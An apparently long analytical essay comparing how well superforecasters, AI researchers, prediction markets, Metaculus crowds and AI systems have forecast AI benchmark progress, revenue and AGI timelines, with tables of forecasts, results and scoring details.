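AI systems are also joining the crowds that planners consult. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* says that bots can compete for prizes and that Metaculus will publish its own AI forecast on every question. A developer of Preseen's system turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. His co-founder told The Straits Times, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that AI would soon dominate such sites. More AI trading should correct many wrong prices, but AI traders have as little reason as human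 traders to lock up money until 2035.

### Whether AI can forecast AI

None of these results shows that AI systems can forecast AI milestones. ForecastBench's data questions don't cover them, and its overall score combines every subject. The summer cup's questions covered the price of oil, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on data centres, among other things, and all had to resolve within about four months. A system could do very well on all of these questions and still be unable to predict when an AI will meet the standard for a reliable employee.

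There are some reasons to doubt AI systems' forecasts of AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI superforecasters have underestimated that progress, just as human ones have. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that asking an AI to adopt the view of people who expect fast progress doesn't help much, because it raises all its estimates without working out what that view implies. When the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Many forecasts of when AI will reach a capability are conditional, including those that assume no deliberate slowdown.

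Forecasting is itself an AI capability, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers, published in February 2026, as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Less than five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. That is short of a clear win, and several superforecasters had argued that the benchmark's design favoured AI. One had expected some system to beat their score by chance eventually, because ForecastBench tests so many.

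## How accurate crowds and experts have been on AI questions

Research on forecasting outside AI gives little reason to trust a date just because it comes from an expert. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). His long study of political forecasts found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 survey of AI researchers, mentions this result but notes that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, so AI experts may have trends to rely on that political experts lack.

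In 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won easily, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023). Tetlock and Mellers picked the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Hindustan Times cites a study by Mellers in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters did events 60 days away.

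In a review, Leech and Yagudin question whether superforecasters' advantage over intelligence analysts was as large as the 30% people often cite. The figure comes from a leak to a newspaper columnist, and much of the data behind it is classified. The analysts traded on a prediction market, while the Good Judgment Project's best forecasts came from a carefully weighted poll, so part of the gap may come from how the forecasts were combined. The analysts also tend to be specialists, but the contest covered many subjects, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have had to forecast the price of the rouble.

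There is very little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made several years ahead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviews this evidence and favors superforecasters over experts. In one study it cites, participants predicted the effects that economic development projects would have two to nine years later, and superforecasters were better than academics at choosing the range in which each result would fall. AI forecasts have since provided a more direct test.

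### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's analysts count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, has the two numbers the wrong way round.)

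By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI benchmarks: the mathematics test MATH, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the reading test QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk …* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
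|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The four outcomes aren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four results. If they were independent, they would be 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If they amount to a single question, the ratio is about 3. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between, probably nearer 3.

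The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

Green technology has progressed more slowly than forecasters expected, while AI has progressed faster. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Their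 better AI forecasts may be due as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

In both groups, the typical member failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals. It may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The crowd of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of tournament participants.

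The institute had also hoped to learn whether accurate short-term forecasters took a particular view of the risk that AI or something else would destroy humanity. The correlations between short-term accuracy and views of this risk were all close to zero.

### Metaculus on AI

In March 2023 an analyst claimed that Metaculus' forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were "near chance", with a Brier score of 0.237. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only some of its AI questions. On all 64 that had resolved, the community prediction scored 0.207. A second version, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result further from 50%, scored 0.182.

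Metaculus' defence is partly right. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability lies between about 30% and 70%, so a mediocre score may only mean that the questions were hard. Someone giving random probabilities would average 0.33. But a forecaster who always says 50% is easy to beat. If only 30% of the questions had resolved Yes, someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 without knowing anything about AI.

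The crowd did better on the 88 questions about a number or date. Metaculus scored these with a continuous version of the ranked probability score, on which lower is better. The community prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the range. The extremized version did slightly worse this time, at 0.103. A Metaculus researcher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that extremizing had made it more so.

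AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reports a comparison of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, of which 56 were about AI. The baseline was a formula that predicts an event from how often it has happened before, which is harder to beat than a guess of 50%. Metaculus beat the formula on AI questions, but by only about 70% of its margin on questions in general. Alexander points out that Metaculus may ask harder questions about AI than about other subjects.

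The funder Open Philanthropy paid for a separate set of 111 AI questions on Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for accuracy. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's Javier Prieto checked the 69 that had resolved. About 70% of the final forecasts were better than spreading probability evenly over the range of possible answers. The average logarithmic score was 0.70, where an even spread scores zero, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about numbers and dates.

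The errors ran in different directions on different topics:

| Topic | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too little progress |
| Computing power | Too much growth |
| Number of research papers | Too much growth |
| Share prices and other economic figures | Slightly too much growth, perhaps by chance |

When Prieto pooled all the questions, the errors cancelled out and there was no sign of bias. The pooled result therefore obscures the crowd's tendency to expect slow progress on the benchmarks.

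Some of the measures weren't very relevant to AI. The questions on computing power included a ranking of supercomputers, which are mostly used for scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period depends a lot on when conferences are held. But when the forecasters expected too much, they were often badly wrong. In those cases the true value was more likely to be in the lowest tenth of their range than anywhere else below the middle.

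Forecasts about two years ahead were about as accurate as those less than one year ahead, and forecasts on questions with 100 forecasters were no more accurate than on questions with 25. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, who answered an earlier set of questions, had a much better average score of 1.77 on numeric questions. This could mean that choosing good forecasters helps, but the two groups answered different questions, and only 11 of the earlier ones were numeric.

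### Forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned some of the first careful forecasts of benchmark scores through the forecasting platform Hypermind. When he checked them a year later, two of the four results were far outside what the crowd had thought likely. The best MMLU score was about 68%, compared with a central forecast of 57%, and the best MATH score was 50.3%. The results on the other two tests, which covered image and video recognition, were less surprising.

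Hypermind's website may have contributed to the error on MMLU. A forecaster commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* complained that the site limited how wide a forecast could be. The forecaster thought a wider range might have included the MMLU result, but was fairly sure it wouldn't have included the MATH result. Steinhardt believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse, though nobody had recorded those researchers' forecasts in advance.

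Steinhardt changed his mind the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* compares forecasts of June 2023 MATH and MMLU scores by Hypermind, Metaculus, the two groups from the 2022 tournament and Steinhardt himself. The experts did pretty well. The comparison supports the tournament's result, but it is hardly a second test because it uses the same experts and two of the same benchmarks.

A newer exercise covers 2025. At the start of that year AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast five benchmarks and several of AI's effects on the world. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results, including how many of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the right answer:

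| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
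| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The ranges contained the right answer 77% of the time on average, which is close to the intended 80% and much better than Hypermind's crowd managed in its first year. (The OSWorld figure probably uses an earlier result of 66.3%.) Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by about as much, on the log-odds scale, as they underestimated it on OSWorld.

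Epoch AI was puzzled that SWE-bench scores hadn't come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems were to blame, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. A few weeks later, OpenAI's audit found enough faulty problems to put the practical maximum score at about 84%. The forecasters may therefore have judged the models correctly but failed to account for the faulty problems.

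The revenue forecast was the worst miss. The starting figure was out of date, and the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even someone who knew that and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents also misjudged how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

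People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. So even in a year of fast progress, expecting more progress didn't make forecasts more accurate among people who already expected a lot of it.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

In early 2023, Alexander compared what had happened with the median dates that 352 AI researchers had given six years earlier for 32 narrow milestones. Six milestones had arrived sooner than expected, and six had arrived later or were overdue. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and win at professional poker in 2019, and Alexander judged both dates exactly right. Only one outcome, the Angry Birds milestone, fell outside their 90% ranges.

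The forecasts were less accurate when AI Impacts asked the same questions, with the same wording, in the summer of 2022. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast date, and none arrived on time or later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% ranges.

Some of the nine milestones had already happened when the researchers answered. An AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 group expected this in 2027. Perhaps people assumed they had misunderstood a question about something AI could already do. That doesn't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey. The median forecasts for those were four, five, five, nine and ten years. There was also almost no correlation between the order in which the researchers expected the milestones and the order in which they arrived.

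Alexander suspects that people give a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a certain difficulty, whatever the current year is. If so, the forecast date should move one year later for every year that passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's date moved three years later, half the six-year shift expected if he is right. The 2016 group may therefore have been lucky to be asked six years before a burst of progress.

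The early grading also missed the largest error, because a forecast with a distant date could not be judged too late until AI reached the milestone. The 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. If a reasonable share of those proofs turn out to be correct, the 2016 date was about 40 years too late and the 2022 date about 11.

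AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did no better. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't formally confirmed the result, which may take several years.

The 2016 survey also shows why scores from separate studies can't be used to compare the groups' skill when the questions are so different. An analyst who checked the survey's milestones gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21, almost the same as the 0.207 that Metaculus' crowd got on its own AI questions. But the researchers were forecasting AI milestones up to ten years away, on tasks such as Lego and laundry, while many of the Metaculus questions were about companies, laws and chips.

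### The expert panel so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, known as LEAP, avoids that problem by asking every group the same questions. "Expert" is a broad category here. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

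The institute apparently hasn't published an official report on the panel's accuracy. Most of the questions are about future years, but a few of the early ones can already be checked.

In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

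The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original long-run trend. The faster pace since 2024, a doubling every 4.2 months, would have given 6 hours. The typical expert seems to have extended the old trend or reached the same number in some other way.

Panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Outside estimates already put the horizon near eight hours, so the superforecasters' median will probably be the closest.

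The panel's forecasts for difficult programming problems were far too low, though the test is tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

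The two figures differ by only three problems. The set had 15, so 33% is five correct answers and 53% would be eight. The figures may come from different models, runs or versions of the problem set, which changes over time. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more, so the lower figure is safer to use, and it is enough to show that the forecast was too low.

With so few problems, luck can also produce a record score. A model that solves one in five hard problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about one time in six, and models from several companies attempt the problems, which raises the chance that one gets lucky. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the earlier models had together solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The experts were too cautious, but their forecast for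 2030 didn't necessarily come true five years early in any meaningful sense.

The FrontierMath results are stronger evidence. By the end of 2025, the best score had already passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts.

Revenue also grew faster than the panel expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd says it had reached $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but they used it for 5.7%. Most were right that AI wouldn't have a large effect on employment or economic growth by then.

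### Who was slowest

Todd's review, published in October 2026, covers about 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually happened in six to 18 months.

He is a LEAP panelist and grades his own forecasts alongside everyone else's, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is fairly hard on himself. Of his five formal forecasts for the panel, he counts two as much too slow and three as within his range. He had given a Millennium problem only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

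The main problem with the ranking is that it depends on the choice of questions. The tournament supports the ranking, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that when LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress. But the superforecasters expected AI to reach the eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts did. They also expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench two years sooner than the experts did, and AI had probably matched them within five months.

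The results also depend on timing, because the review came out in October and many of the panel's forecasts are for the end of 2026. A record score can only rise, so a forecast that was too low can be identified before the deadline, but one that was too high can't be identified until the deadline passes. Todd acknowledges that his forecast of $225 billion a year in earnings for the leading AI companies may still turn out too high.

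Company leaders' forecasts are even harder to score. They rarely give probabilities or resolution criteria, so someone has to decide afterwards what they meant, and people remember the striking claims. A six-month promise delayed by up to a year takes up to three times as long as promised, and at the same ratio a three-year promise could take nine years. Some current and former leaders have also been right when most experts were wrong. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the recent progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

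The scenario *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme, also did well. Todd says that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it described. Its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

Nearly all of these outcomes come from 2022 to 2026, when language models improved very quickly. Forecasters who lean towards fast progress look skilful in such a period, but would look worse if progress slowed. A study of 64 Metaculus questions in July 2021, which Prieto cites, found weak signs of the opposite bias, with forecasters expecting slightly too much progress. This pre-ChatGPT evidence was inconclusive, but it is a reason not to add a fixed correction to every forecast.

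### Markets and experts on the same question

Forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark went from too low to too high after a single announcement. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. AI Digest's respondents who answered before the news had a median well below the final score of 40.7%, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The combined median of 40% was very close to the final score because the two errors offset each other.

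Other crowds over-reacted more. In February 2025 the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7% and a lower quartile of 52%. Traders in the cash-prize version of a Manifold market with the same title put 59% on a score above 50%. By October, traders in the play-money version erred in the other direction, putting 57% on a score of 35% or less. They gave 9% to the bin between 40% and 45%, which contained the result. Traders in the cash-prize version had given that bin 12% in February, so the later forecast was slightly worse despite eight more months of information.

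This is about the most direct comparison on record between a market, a platform and a group with some AI knowledge. The survey did best, but a single question with 15 people on one side is too little evidence to show which is most accurate. Anyone could take part in the survey, so its respondents weren't a panel of experts.

Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket, where traders bet large sums, has a published record on AI milestones that anyone has scored against experts answering the same questions on the same day. The markets in the big geopolitical tournament competed against polls of volunteers. Studies from other fields are of little help here. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes research from 2010 in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box office revenue.

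The blog argues that 3% is more impressive than it sounds. Adding the teams' past results to a football model based only on which side was playing at home reduced its error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market's error was another 0.4 points lower. But sports leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, which leaves good forecasters little room to improve on a naive forecast, whereas benchmark scores have followed fairly steady trends. A market might therefore improve on a naive forecast more for AI than for football, or it might do no better than extending the trend line on METR's chart.

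A proper comparison would be easy to set up because LEAP already surveys its experts and superforecasters every month. If some of its questions copied the wording of open contracts on Kalshi or Polymarket, the institute could record the market price and the date implied by a simple trend on the day each person answered. If those questions covered different abilities and resolved within a year, the institute would have a few dozen results by the end of 2028, including some from a period when progress might be slower.

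## What crowds and experts now say about general AI

Forecasters disagree more about general AI than about almost any other milestone. The newest published medians run from September 2027 to 2098:

| Forecast and milestone | Asked | Condition | Who answered | Median or price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI": one system passes four tests | 26 October 2026 | None | About 1,800 people | September 2027 |
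| Metaculus, "first general AI system": one system passes four harder tests | 26 October 2026 | None | About 1,900 people | November 2030 |
| LEAP: AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | It arrives before 2100 | Experts | 2050 |
| LEAP, same milestone | April–May 2026 | It arrives before 2100 | Superforecasters | 2047 |
| AI Impacts: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted | 1,580 AI researchers | 2042 |
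| AI Impacts: every occupation can be automated | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted | Same survey | 2098 |
| Manifold, copy of Metaculus' "first general AI system" | April 2026 | None | 23 traders | 2036 (mean) |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | April 2026 | None | Traders | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi and Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | About December 2025 | None | Traders | 11–15% |

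All of these are older than METR's November study of Anthropic. After that study, the AI Futures Project moved its main dates to 2027, thezvi reports.

The April prices come from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page for trading the Kalshi contracts. They imply a hazard of about 13% a year from 2027 on, which would take the cumulative probability past 50% in autumn 2030. That is close to Metaculus' November 2030, but the contract pays out when OpenAI announces AGI by its own definition. It would not pay out if another company built AGI first and OpenAI made no announcement.

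The Information, which reported the 11–15% range, added that Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* also gives 2036, but that date is a mean, which a few traders who expect a very late date can make years later. Two months earlier, the Metaculus median for the same criteria was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*.

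### What each question counts as general AI

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the criteria for Metaculus' easier question. A single system has to:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest that no longer runs;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
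- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine. It must also do well on MMLU and on programming problems like those used in job interviews. Finally, it must control a robot well enough to assemble a model Ferrari, as the blog Forecasting AI Futures points out. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a vote by the question's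 author and two AI experts.

The robotics requirement may explain why this date isn't earlier. A third Metaculus question asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the median is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the "first general AI system". Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the third question. Still, it is coherent to expect superintelligence before an AI that can build a model car.

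Passing these tests might not convince many people that AGI had arrived. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator wouldn't feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, though only seven people had traded.

LEAP's definition is about work. A commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute fixes the comparison at 2025 performance, so the bar doesn't rise as professionals start using AI themselves. More than half of LEAP's panelists also have to agree that such a system exists. (A footnote in the same post gives a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks.)

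### What LEAP's condition does to the date

LEAP asked for two numbers, the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and the likely year if it does. The median expert gave 80% for the first. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall ones:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
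| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%. Their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is 40%, so their unconditional median is later than 2047.

The result is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers. Experts who are more confident that AGI will arrive before 2100 may also expect it earlier, so the median of the experts' unconditional dates could differ from 2057 by some years.

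Metaculus' medians already allow for the possibility that general AI never arrives, so 2057 is the fairer LEAP figure to compare with them. Using it widens the gap between Metaculus' median for the "first general AI system" and the LEAP experts' forecast from 20 years to 27.

### Why the dates are so far apart

Some of the 27-year gap comes from comparing forecasts made at different times. On 20 June 2026, about six weeks after LEAP's survey closed, the Metaculus median was February 2033. Using forecasts from about the same time therefore narrows the gap by more than two years.

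The AI Impacts survey is much older, but its age alone does not explain its late date. In February 2025, soon after AI Impacts had collected its answers, Metaculus' median for the "first general AI system" was April 2030, 12 years earlier than the survey's median. The gap is still 12 years. Researchers might well give an earlier date today, since the survey's median has fallen from 2061 in 2016 to 2042.

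Definitions make a much bigger difference. As in 2023, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expect the automation of every occupation to come much later than machines that can do every task, this time by 56 years, Portfolio reports. The forecasts on Metaculus' two questions are only about three years apart, down from more than five a year earlier.

The AI Impacts median date is about 15 years earlier than LEAP's unconditional one, even though the AI Impacts definition is stricter and should mean a later date. It requires machines that can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and such machines would meet nearly all of LEAP's standard. The AI Impacts median forecast gives a 50% chance of reaching this by 2042, while LEAP's experts give their easier milestone only about a 25% chance by then.

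Wording can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years, which may explain part of the gap. Another part may be the extra time a system needs to go on sale and convince LEAP's panel. The two groups also differ in background. More than half the experts in an earlier LEAP wave were economists or policy staff, while AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers only people who had published at leading AI venues.

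Even that survey probably missed many of the people closest to the newest models. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and had a response rate of 10%. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it found names.

Staff at those companies expect much faster progress than outsiders do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to US adults. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The staff see new models early and get more out of them. Among staff, 59% say AI cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less,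 compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Staff also chose to work at a company built on the expectation of powerful AI, so their answers may reflect the views they joined with as much as what they have learned there.

Another group of researchers gave answers close to the Metaculus crowd's. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer falls between 2029 and 2031. Yet 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or at most five years away. The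 sample is small and the definition loose, but the results show that a claim about what AI researchers expect means little unless it specifies what they were asked.

Some of the disagreement would remain however the question was worded. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

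### How the Metaculus dates moved

Metaculus' median for weakly general AI is only about six weeks earlier than it was in October 2025, which makes the crowd look steady. Stored copies of both questions show how far the dates have swung:

| Copy from | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
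| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the crowd's forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by 16 months, even though benchmark scores were ahead of most of the forecasts Todd reviewed.

Much of this was due to the passage of time. The August 2025 forecast had quartiles of January 2026 and June 2030. If its probability is spread evenly between the published points, about 34% fell on dates before 20 June 2026. Removing that 34% and rescaling the rest moves the median to about May 2029. The actual median on 20 June 2026 was June 2028, almost a year earlier. So the forecasters had either become more optimistic or not updated old forecasts that still put probability on past dates.

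The median for the harder question moved 38 months later between February and October 2025, and the same calculation explains only about 20 of those months. On this question, the crowd does seem to have become more cautious, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did that year.

The odd criteria could also explain why good benchmark results didn't bring the easier milestone closer. Better scores in programming or mathematics are little evidence that a system can play Montezuma's Revenge, and companies that train on most of the web are unlikely to keep the number of SAT exams in their training data below ten. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that Metaculus' median was 18 October 2025 when the market opened. One trader bet on "no" because of the video game and unified-system requirements. The Metaculus question stayed open after that date.

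By late October 2026, the forecast date for the easier milestone had moved almost a year earlier in three months, and the date for the harder one had moved nearly two years earlier. The passing of time can't explain these shifts. GPT-6 Astra had come out in September and done well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which may have made an old Atari game seem like less of an obstacle. AI also seemed to have solved a Millennium problem that month.

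New participants could have produced the same shift. The newest 57 or so forecasts on the easier question carry half the weight, and the number of forecasters rose from about 1,700 in June to about 1,800 in October. Interest also picked up, with 65 comments on the question in those four months compared with 52 in the previous eight. The rounded headcount doesn't show whether existing forecasters changed their minds or newcomers outweighed them. Finding out would require tracking the people who forecast at both dates, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it repeated its question about AI's impact in 2040.

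The trend is clearer over a longer period. Sarma and colleagues say Metaculus forecasts for both milestones moved from about 50 years away to about five years away by 2025.

### What a gap between crowd and experts can show

LEAP provides the cleanest comparison because its experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks. Their conditional medians are only three years apart, while the middle half of the experts' forecast spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. Whether forecasters are skilled in AI or in forecasting seems to make little difference to the date they give on this question. However, superforecasters aren't a self-selected crowd, and LEAP hasn't asked Metaculus' users for a forecast based on its definition.

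One person could accept both the Metaculus and LEAP dates, which are 27 years apart, by expecting a system to pass Metaculus' tests in 2030 and take decades more to master every office job. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the groups disagree about the speed of AI. Someone who finds that delay implausible has reason to think one of the groups is wrong, but the dates alone don't show which.

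Despite their names, LEAP's AGI question could resolve before Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI. An AI that met LEAP's definition might fail the Metaculus test because its training data included thousands of SAT exams. The Metaculus date is therefore not the earliest possible date for LEAP's AGI.

Averaging November 2030 and 2057 would give a date in 2044 that doesn't correspond to any particular milestone. An insurance company deciding whether AI will be able to do its office work in the late 2030s needs LEAP's forecast of 20% by 2039. Metaculus's 75% by October 2036 is for a different kind of AI, so it would mislead the company even if it were perfectly calibrated.
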